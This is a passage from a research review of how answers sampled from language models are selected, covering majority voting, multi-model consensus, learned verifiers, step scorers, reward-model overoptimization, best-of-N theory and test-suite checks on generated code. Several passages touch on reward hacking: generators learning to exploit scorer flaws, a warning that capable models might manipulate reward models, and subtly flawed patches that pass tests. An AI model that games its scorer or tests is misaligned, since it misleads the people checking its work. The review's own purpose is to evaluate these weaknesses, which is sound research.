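Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, tested more directly what happens to rare correct answers. Their model, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, reads a geometry problem and a description of the given facts, then writes a derivation that ends in a number. They built a set of 441 hard problems, including 406 that an existing geometry solver had failed to solve. The model generated 16 answers to each problem, and a second fine-tuned Qwen model estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

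The study's evaluation method is CRV, short for "Coverage, Realization, and Validity Evidence". Realization is the accuracy of the returned answer, and validity evidence is a critic's verdict on the derivation. The study's main voting method is verifier-weighted self-consistency (WSC), which gives more weight to samples that the verifier rates more highly.

A single sample was right 24.2% of the time. With 16 samples, a majority vote was right on 33.56% of the problems, the highest-scoring sample was right on 36.51%, and a weighted vote was right on 37.99%. Coverage was 68.93%. Going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage by 8.6 points but the weighted vote's accuracy by only 0.1, so the selection gap between them widened from 22.45 to 30.94 points. Using a generator twice as large raised coverage by 2.8 points but did not clearly improve the weighted vote's accuracy.

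Yue and Qu then grouped the problems by how many of the 16 samples were correct.

| Correct samples | Random choice | Highest score | Weighted vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.3% | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 26.6% | 13.5% |
| 3 or more | 45.7% | 67.7% | 75.6% |

When only one or two samples were correct, choosing the highest-scoring answer worked two to three times as well as the weighted vote, which did about as well as choosing at random. When three or more were correct, the weighted vote did better. Adding up scores across matching answers protects against a single wrong answer with a high score, but a correct answer that appears only once has no matching answers to raise its total.

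Problems with few correct samples might be harder to judge. To separate difficulty from the number of correct samples, Yue and Qu compared runs on 75 problems that had one or two correct samples in some runs and at least three in others. The weighted vote was right 25 percentage points more often in the runs with at least three. The answers in those runs may also have been better in other ways, so this does not prove that the count alone made the difference.

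Most of the correct answers in this study seem to have come from faulty derivations. For each of 195 covered problems, Yue and Qu took one derivation that reached the correct answer and had GPT-5.4 assess it without telling it whether the answer was right. GPT-5.4 judged 12 derivations to be supported by the given facts, refuted 181 and rated two as uncertain. Human reviewers checked 20 of these verdicts, including eight refutations, and agreed with all of them. GPT-5.4 may still have been too strict, since about 12% of its refutations concerned facts that the text description left open.

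This is very different from what Brown and colleagues found on grade-school problems. If the critic is mostly right, the 68.93% greatly overstates how often the model can solve these problems, and better checking of derivations would close little of the gap. In 177 of the 195 cases, the critic gave the correct-answer derivation the same rating as a wrong-answer one.

### Voting can hurt on most questions while the average rises

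In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from two small models, a Qwen and a Llama, on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting slightly improved average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the Qwen model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the Llama model. But it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

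Average accuracy can rise because the losses are smaller than the gains. If the model is right 15% of the time on a question and a wrong answer is more common, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 15 points. If the model is right 40% of the time and the wrong answers are split, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60 points. The Llama result is less surprising than the Qwen one, since random guessing on these four-option questions would be right 25% of the time.

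In Bahuguna's data, strong agreement among a model's samples was not a reliable sign that the answer was right. When at least three-quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than when its samples were most divided. Bahuguna also tried accepting the leading answer after eight samples if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise taking a vote of all 64. This used fewer samples, but accuracy was about the same as always using 64.

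Larger models can also give the same wrong answer consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses 265,000 samples that 53 people in a graduate computer-science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, drawing 50 per question. On GPQA, the full GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but was no more accurate. At least 80% of the full GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Agreement was still somewhat informative, since its rank correlation with whether the majority was right was positive for every model and benchmark, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

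The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 of the questions with one prompt and fixed versions, and again found that GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller model but equally accurate.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are much more accurate than the models Wang and colleagues used, so voting has fewer errors to fix. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that gains from voting with newer models level off early and sometimes reverse when many answers are sampled.

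It's hard to tell what reasoning itself does to voting, because reasoning models usually differ from other models in their training too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, got around this with two Qwen3 models that can answer with reasoning switched on or off. He drew eight samples per problem on five mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

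collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong samples for the problem, nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a, and the sum is over the distinct wrong answers. If three of five wrong samples give the same answer, and the other two differ from it and from each other, the index is 6/20, or 0.3.

Reasoning raised the average index in all ten comparisons. On AIME problems, for example, the larger model's average rose from 0.10 to 0.19. The index also rose in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could make using only problems where the model made at least two errors in each mode. This restriction matters because models make fewer errors when they reason, and the errors that remain might just come from problems with more tempting wrong answers.

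Reasoning thus makes wrong answers more likely to win a vote on problems where the model is usually wrong, but it also makes these problems rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly canceled out on a benchmark of 500 MATH problems, where voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors made with a single sample, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

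Giving more weight to confident answers did not help. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain vote after he corrected for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

A different kind of evidence can correct more errors than additional votes. Ma and Zhang started with 16-sample votes from each of their three reasoning models, then collected eight more answers from the same model. They replaced the original winner only if at least six of the eight agreed on another answer, which almost never happened. They then had the model write eight programs to solve the problem instead, and applied the same rule to the programs' outputs. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. They did not test whether running the code caused the improvement.

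### Agreement among different models

Repeated samples from one model share its misconceptions, so a natural remedy is to ask several models. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) argues for this. Liu drew 12 answers per problem from a large Qwen model and compared ways of choosing among them, including a vote among the 12 and the consensus of four models from different developers. Those four, which included Qwen, each solved the problem once without seeing the 12 answers.

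| Benchmark | Vote among Qwen's samples | Consensus of four models | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

On AIME, the consensus found every correct answer that Qwen had produced. On GPQA, it recovered little of the gap, and its advantage over voting was not statistically significant.

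Some of the improvement probably comes from the other models' ability, not just their independence. When Liu used a panel's consensus directly as the answer, it was right on 70% of the AIME problems, more than the coverage of Qwen's 12 samples. He also tested panels matched for accuracy and concluded that consensus worked because the models' errors differed.

Liu's theory also shows where consensus must fail. Suppose a problem has a tempting wrong answer, and each of M models that gets the problem wrong gives this answer with probability s. If p is the probability that a model is right on a given problem, then

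chance that all M models agree on the wrong answer = s^M × average of (1 − p)^M over problems

For example, suppose four models are each right half the time, with s = 0.8. If their errors are independent, they all give the same wrong answer on 2.6% of problems. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, Liu's formula gives 11%. No rule based on agreement can detect these cases. Liu found none on AIME, but found them on 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge with up to ten options per question. Multiple choice makes matching errors more likely because there are only a few wrong answers.

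The results are worse on yes-or-no questions, where all wrong answers are the same. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, pooled 25 samples from each of five open models on questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. None of their five ways of combining the 125 responses consistently beat a single sample. On the forecasting questions, every method did about as well as chance, but this is weak evidence against voting because the models may have had no useful information to combine.

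Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also asked models to choose A, B, C or D after reading a string of random characters. There was no correct answer, but some pairs of models still chose the same letter more often than chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. This suggests that models can agree for reasons unrelated to what they know. The researchers argue that combining answers works in mathematics because verifiers can filter out the wrong ones. But Wang and colleagues got large gains without a verifier, so a likelier reason is that a mathematical problem has many possible wrong answers, which makes models' errors less likely to match.

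A vote among models can also do worse than the best of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. Identifying the best model requires some questions with known answers, but a user who has them may do better relying on that model than holding a vote.

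Ma and Zhang reached a similar conclusion in mathematics. Letting a stronger model override a weaker model's vote sometimes improved on the weaker model. But no combination clearly beat the stronger model alone, even when the stronger model had only eight samples and the combination added 16 from the weaker one.

Choosing models from different developers may reduce shared errors, though the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and also when they are more accurate. Hossain and colleagues, who studied models as judges, found about as much correlation between models from different providers as between models from the same provider.

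*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested two much stronger models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on finance questions and on reworded versions with the same meaning. According to Bahuguna's summary, the models were right about nine times in ten, but 60% of their errors were answers they repeated on at least 80% of the versions. The two models shared these repeated errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. A supervisor who rephrased the question or consulted the second model would therefore often get the same wrong answer again.

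## Ranking experiments: learned verifiers and reward models

A majority vote usually discards a correct answer that appears only once or twice among the samples. A model trained to score answers could still select it, because it scores each answer separately. Such models often beat voting, but they also give high scores to some wrong answers, and every extra sample is another chance to draw one.

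### Learning from final answers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) created the GSM8K word problems and used them to train a verifier in three steps.

1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on about 7,500 problems with written solutions.
2. They sampled 100 solutions to each of these problems from the generator and labeled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer.
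3. They trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate from a problem and a solution the probability that the solution is correct.

For each test problem, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 new solutions and returned the one with the highest estimated probability of being correct. Using a generator and a verifier with 6 billion parameters each, this method did slightly better than a single answer from a fine-tuned model with 175 billion. The method did not help when the training set was small. They believed that the verifier then memorized the answers to the training problems before it learned to recognize sound reasoning.

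More passes over the training data kept improving the generator's accuracy on a single try, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 tries soon fell because its answers became less varied. The researchers therefore stopped training it after two passes. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The researchers suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

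With the smaller models, accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues argued that beyond that point, the risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier outweighs the benefit of a wider search.

Choosing the answer by a vote among several of the highest-scoring solutions improved accuracy. The vote worked best with the top three to five solutions out of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 out of 3,200. Voting prevents one wrong solution with an inflated score from deciding the result, but several that share an answer still can.

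The labels were another source of error. Some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The second step labels these solutions correct, so the verifier partly learns to approve faulty reasoning.

### Scoring each step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a scorer. An outcome-supervised reward model learns from one label per solution, as in the method above, while a process-supervised reward model learns from a label for each step. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark.

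The process-supervised model, or step scorer, estimates the probability that each step is correct. The solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so a single low one gives the whole solution a low score. If nine steps get 0.99 each and the tenth gets 0.2, the solution scores 0.18.

The researchers mostly gave the labelers solutions that their current step scorer rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, so they knew the scorer had misjudged at least one step in each. In smaller experiments, they estimated that choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing them at random.

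A version of GPT-4 generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems, and the step scorer picked one solution per problem. Its pick was correct for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome-supervised model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the step scorer's lead over both grew with the number of samples. The step scorer regularly found correct solutions to problems that the generator solved only a few percent of the time.

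Lightman and colleagues also tested the three selectors on recent exams, with 100 samples per question. These included AP exams, which are for American high-school students taking college-level courses, and the AMC, a mathematics competition.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome-supervised | Step scorer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
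| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The outcome-supervised model beat the vote overall only because of the AMC questions. The vote did better on all three AP exams, though each had only 45 to 60 questions.

The two models learned from different solutions, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of labeling steps. The researchers therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, which the large step scorer labeled instead of people. Step labels gave the best results with every amount of training data. Whole-solution labels from the large scorer also worked better than labels based on the final answer, probably because the large scorer could reject solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

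Lightman and colleagues think step labels work better because they show where a solution went wrong. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake, so a label that only marks a solution as wrong adds little information.

Step labels could be useful for oversight because people can in principle provide them without knowing the final answer. The experiment did not test this, because the labelers saw the correct final answer to each problem. They had also passed a screening test that required at least 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels.

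Having people label each step of a solution is expensive. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to avoid this. A model reasons about a solution and then predicts whether it is correct, and training rewards only the accuracy of that prediction. Since a model that checks the steps well should predict more accurately, the reward should also train it to check steps better. This depends on faulty steps leading to wrong answers, which they don't always do.

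Step scorers can also fail on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites earlier research in which these scorers typically did poorly on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, while ordinary language models prompted to critique each step did better. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that a generator trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit the scorer's flaws without reasoning any better.

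### Measuring overoptimization

With mathematics problems, researchers can use an answer key to see when selection starts to make results worse. For open-ended requests, they would need people to rate a very large number of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer.

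The gold model compared pairs of answers to ordinary written requests, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then drew n answers to a request, picked the one with the highest proxy score and checked its gold score. As n grew, the gold score rose at first and then fell. The proxy score kept rising, so a user who saw only that score would not have known that the gold score was falling.

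To describe the pattern, they measured how much selection changes the distribution of answers, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n, this depends only on n. Let u be the share of ordinary samples that an answer outscores. Selecting the best of n makes that answer n·u^(n−1) times as likely as it was before. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, which works out to

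KL = log n − (n−1)/n

if no two answers have the same score. With d defined as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where zero is the average score of an unselected answer. The constants α and β depend on the proxy model. When d is small, the gold score rises at a rate of about α. The β term grows faster and eventually outweighs it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance.

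The following table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Samples (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The decline is slow because d grows only as the square root of the logarithm of n. With these values, every sample after the first 147 makes the result worse, but it would take about 24 million samples to lose the whole gain.

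Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. The prediction held, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so they allowed more selection before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller generator's.

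The researchers attribute the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may give the highest score to an extremely long answer that people would dislike. Normally distributed noise in the proxy's scores would not explain the decline, since more selection would then still help.

The gold model is an imperfect substitute for people. The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. The proxy and the gold model were both GPT-3 models, so they may share errors that a person would notice. The researchers doubted that their models were capable enough to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and warned that the pattern might not hold for models that are.

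*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a related pattern in models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Win rates judged by GPT-4 followed d(α − β log d), the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning.

### How many samples to draw

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out mathematically how the best number of samples depends on the reward model and the generator. They measure the reward model's error, ε, as the root-mean-square difference between its score and the true quality of an answer, over ordinary samples. They measure the generator by its coverage coefficient:

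C = average of π*(y)/π(y) over answers y drawn from π*

Here π(y) is the probability that the generator produces answer y, and π* is a better distribution the user would like to match. Suppose answers are either correct or incorrect, the generator is correct with probability p, and π* keeps only the correct answers, in their original proportions. Each correct answer is then 1/p times as likely under π* as under π, so C = 1/p. Despite its name, a high coverage coefficient is bad, because it means good answers are rare among the samples.

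If quality runs from 0 to 1, the expected quality of the best-of-N answer falls short of the average under π* by at most about

(C/N) × log(1/ε) + √N × ε

leaving out constant factors. The first term covers the risk that the samples include no good answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second covers the reward model's errors. Selecting the best of N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it was before. The mean squared error among selected answers can therefore be N times as large as among ordinary samples, and its square root is √N × ε.

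The two terms are equal when N is about

(C × log(1/ε) / ε)^(2/3)

The best N is therefore larger when good answers are rarer and when the reward model is more accurate. A user rarely knows C or ε for a particular question, so it is hard to tell when to stop sampling.

Scoring errors that are very rare among ordinary samples can determine which answer is selected when N is large. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but scores higher than any answer without this error. Selecting the highest-scoring answer returns a worthless one 1% of the time with 100 samples, 63% with 10,000, and 95% with 30,000.

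Huang and colleagues proved that on some problems the loss grows in proportion to √N × ε, apart from logarithmic factors. On some problems, even the best N leaves a shortfall of about ε^(2/3), while the best possible method could reduce it to about ε when C is moderate. If ε is 0.001, the first shortfall is roughly ten times the second.

#### A more cautious rule

Their alternative is to limit how much a high score can raise an answer's chance of being returned. Instead of always returning the top-scoring answer, the method aims to return answer y with probability

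π(y) × max(0, (score(y) − λ)/β)

The user chooses β, which sets how cautious the rule is (it is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' formula). The value of λ is the one that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To apply the rule, a program estimates λ from N samples, then goes through them, accepting each with a probability proportional to the second factor, and returns the first one it accepts.

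Suppose 1% of answers score 1 and the rest score 0. With β = 0.1, λ is −0.09, so the second factor is 10.9 for a high-scoring answer and 0.9 for any other. The rule returns a high-scoring answer 10.9% of the time, however many samples the user draws, whereas best-of-1,000 would almost always return one. The rule therefore avoids most of the damage if the high scores are mistakes, but loses most of the benefit if they are deserved. A smaller β makes the rule favor high scores more strongly, and at β = 0.01 it always returns a high-scoring answer in this example.

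The proof guarantees a minimum performance that depends on β, and more samples cannot push the result below it. With the ideal β, this minimum matches the best that any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor. But the ideal β is ε/√C, so the user must estimate ε and C or tune β on problems with known answers.

Huang and colleagues compared the rule with best-of-8,192 on several tasks. The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over ordinary samples from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model.

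| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, cautious rule | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, cautious rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

On GSM8K, the cautious rule clearly helped with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. The margins of error on MATH are about four points, so the differences there could be due to chance. The comparison also favors the cautious rule, because its reported results use the best β tried.

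The theory predicts small differences for tasks like these. When answers are either right or wrong, selection has to raise the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, 1/p. In that case, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal. The cautious rule might help more when quality varies by degree, but these experiments did not test that in detail.

### Combining weak verifiers

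Another approach is to improve the score by combining many imperfect verifiers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues did this with Weaver, the method whose results on graduate-level science questions appeared earlier, using 33 open reward models and AI judges. A simple average weights all 33 equally, although their individual success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weaver gives more weight to the better verifiers, which it identifies mostly from how often they agree with one another.

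The method first turns each score into a verdict of accept or reject and drops verifiers that seem uninformative. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, and let verifier i have true acceptance rate tᵢ and false acceptance rate fᵢ. If the verifiers err independently, the covariance between the verdicts of verifiers i and j is

p(1−p)(tᵢ − fᵢ)(tⱼ − fⱼ)

A verifier that guesses has t equal to f, so its verdicts have zero covariance with other verifiers' verdicts. With three or more informative verifiers, these equations determine each verifier's t − f, provided most verifiers are better than chance. Each verifier's overall acceptance rate then gives t and f separately. Labels are needed only to estimate p and set the thresholds for accepting an answer.

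To score an answer, Weaver starts with the odds p/(1−p) and multiplies them by t/f for each verifier that accepts the answer and by (1−t)/(1−f) for each that rejects it. Suppose a good verifier has t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, and a poor one has t = 0.6 and f = 0.5. A simple vote would give the same score to an answer that only the good verifier accepts and an answer that only the poor one accepts. Weaver multiplies the odds by 2.4 in the first case and by about a sixth in the second.

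The main results are based on 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B generated for each question. RewardBench, which appears in two rows, is a popular benchmark for ranking reward models.

| Selector | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sample | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% |
| Top reward model on RewardBench | 78.2% | 49.7% | 86.0% | 77.0% |
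| Average of RewardBench's top ten | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |

Weaver averaged 87.7% accuracy across the four benchmarks, compared with 72.2% for the vote. The remaining selection gap was 4.2 points.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues say the method needs labels for about 1% of the questions, which can mean as few as five to ten. In a separate test of the effect of label count, average accuracy was 84.5% with 1% of the labels and 87.5% with 5%, which is closer to the main result. The labeled questions also came from the test set, so a user would need questions with known answers that closely resemble the ones she wants to solve. The method still uses labels efficiently. When the researchers learned the weights directly, accuracy was about 20 points lower with 1% of the labels than with all of them.

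The researchers also grouped questions by the ratio of correct to incorrect answers and fitted a separate model to each group. A user without an answer key would have to estimate this ratio.

The method's assumption that verifiers err independently is a weakness. If several verifiers accept the same wrong answers, the method can treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Iyengar found many shared errors in the answers and verdicts that Saad-Falcon and colleagues released. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight AI judges. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones, so a favorable verdict less than doubled the odds that an answer was correct.

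Asking nine judges instead of one did not fix this on MATH-500, where it changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, it produced the gain of up to 4.8 points mentioned earlier.

Weaver's combined score, a weighted combination of verifiers, had the opposite pattern. Its highest-scoring answer was correct 86–93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% when judges selected the answer. But on GPQA, it was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% when selection used a single judge call per answer.

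Iyengar's 43% comes from 646 GPQA questions and answers by Llama 3.1, while the 72.1% in the table comes from the smaller GPQA Diamond set and answers by Llama 3.3, so the two figures do not directly contradict each other. Still, such a large difference suggests that the method's success on one set of questions may not carry over to a similar set.

### What predicts a good selector

One way to choose a reward model is by its score on a public benchmark such as RewardBench, which measures how often a model prefers the better of two responses. The Weaver experiments offer a limited test of whether this score predicts best-of-n results. The top-ranked model beat a majority vote on three of the four benchmarks, but on MATH-500 it did no better than taking one sample. Averaging the scores of the top ten models did worse than one sample on both MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. A high rank therefore does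 not guarantee good selection, but measuring how strongly the two are related would require testing many reward models individually.

Pairwise accuracy can be a poor guide to selection among many answers, which Dorner and colleagues showed depends on the few with the highest scores. Iyengar's forecast for a coding agent changed substantially with the distribution used for these top scores. It was about five points too high with the measured distribution and about seven points too low with a normal distribution.

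A scorer can also look accurate because it recognizes easy problems. In Iyengar's data on software bugs, an AI verifier gave higher scores to attempts at bugs that the agent usually fixed. A successful attempt outscored a failed one 79% of the time when the two were at different bugs, and 75% of the time when they were at the same bug. Only the second number matters for selection, since a user chooses among answers to one question.

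Size is also an unreliable guide to how well a reward model selects answers. Larger proxy models did better in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but they shared an architecture and training data. Huang and colleagues tested different reward models, and the one with 3 billion parameters improved MATH accuracy nearly twice as much as the one with 7 billion, though the larger model was slightly ahead on GSM8K. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand selection equally well, whatever their size. If so, held-out error is a better guide than size, at least among similar models.

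Changing the generator can change how well a selector works. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from the larger model more often. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set the passing score for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. If a user switches to a stronger generator and keeps the old passing score, the selector will probably accept wrong answers more often.

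The most dependable way to compare selectors is to test them on problems with known answers, using samples from the generator that the user will deploy. Iyengar tried this for choosing how many answers to draw and how many judge calls to make. Settings chosen using 32 labeled samples per problem on half of the problems came within 0.1 points of the best available on the other half, for both MATH-500 and GPQA. Such a test is easy to run when an answer key exists, but a supervisor whose AI system does work that nobody can grade reliably has no comparable way to find out which selector to trust.

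## Test-suite and proof-checker studies

A test suite usually returns the same result each time it runs on a given program, and style or confident wording cannot affect that result as they might affect an AI judge's decision. But someone who samples programs until one passes may end up with a program that fails on inputs the tests don't cover.

### Retesting accepted programs

Stroebl and colleagues measured how often this happens on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. They used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct only if it also passed a much larger test set written by other researchers. They collected at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

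The weaker a model was on a single try, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong, and this relationship was nearly linear across models from several developers. The share of accepted programs that are correct sets the ceiling described earlier. For many of the models, that ceiling was below GPT-4o's single-try accuracy, so no number of samples would let them match it.

In one HumanEval exercise, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also rounded each number down to an integer, so 2.5 became 2. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers. Other accepted programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

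Poor tests on some exercises caused most of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP exercises, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct. The larger test sets have faults too. The researchers dropped 14 HumanEval exercises because some programs passed the larger set but failed the original one. Some exercises don't specify what to do with an empty list, so a few of the "wrong" programs may be reasonable.

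### Two error rates that move in opposite directions

Iyengar reanalyzed the HumanEval data and found that the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between single-try accuracy and this false acceptance rate was 0.97. This seems to contradict the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are wrong more often.

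Both findings can be true because Iyengar's figures are shares of the wrong programs, while Stroebl and colleagues' main result is about shares of the accepted programs.

| | Weak model (p = 0.1, f = 0.05) | Strong model (p = 0.9, f = 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct programs | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 45 | 30 |
| Share of accepted programs that are correct | 69% | 97% |

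The strong model's wrong programs are six times as likely to pass as the weak model's, but it writes so few of them that its accepted programs are much more reliable. Raising the probability of a correct program from p = 0.1 to p = 0.9 multiplies the odds by 81, so the false acceptance rate would have to rise 81-fold to cancel the improvement. The false acceptance rate rose about 21-fold from Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o.

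A likely reason for the rise is that weak models' wrong programs often fail on ordinary inputs, while strong models' errors are more often in unusual cases that the tests leave out.

For a supervisor who wants working code, the relevant rate is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and GPT-4o is clearly better on it. If she relies on the tests to catch the remaining errors, the relevant rate is the share of wrong programs the tests reject, which is over 98% for Vicuna-7B but only 69% for GPT-4o.

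### When accepted errors have a cost

Code with a hidden bug can be worse than no code. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct accepted program a value of 1, no accepted program a value of 0, and a wrong accepted program a penalty between 0 and 8. They ignored the cost of computing. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared.

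As in the earlier example, the cause is a mix of easy and hard problems. Llama 3.1 8B found 58% of the HumanEval exercises easy, and on these an average of 87% of its programs were correct. On the rest, only 13% of its programs were correct. The tests accepted all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones, so an accepted program was correct 96% of the time on an easy exercise but only 37% of the time on a hard one. After two attempts, the model had an accepted program for 99% of the easy exercises, so further attempts went almost entirely to hard ones.

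If an error does as much harm as a correct program does good, these values give an average net benefit of 0.45 per exercise with one attempt, 0.47 with two and 0.46 with three, falling toward 0.43 with more attempts. If an error does twice as much harm, one attempt is best. If it does ten times as much, using the model at all does more harm than good.

The best number of attempts was larger for the Code Llama and Command models when errors did little harm, because their false acceptances became more common only gradually as attempts increased. The researchers found no intuitive explanation for why these models differed. They used tests written by people, which users with a new problem rarely have. Both kinds of error could be more common with tests written by a language model.

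### Tests of coding agents

SWE-bench tests agents on real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects. The agent gets a description of the issue and the project's code, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The patch passes if it satisfies the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these tasks that engineers screened for unfair tests. Because the developers wrote the tests for their own fix, the tests can miss errors in a different patch.

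Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 patches that had passed the tests for SWE-bench Verified, all written by the 30 leading agents. They had a language model write additional tests in two stages. The model first wrote tests for fix-related code that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote subtly flawed patches that passed the existing tests, along with new tests to catch them.

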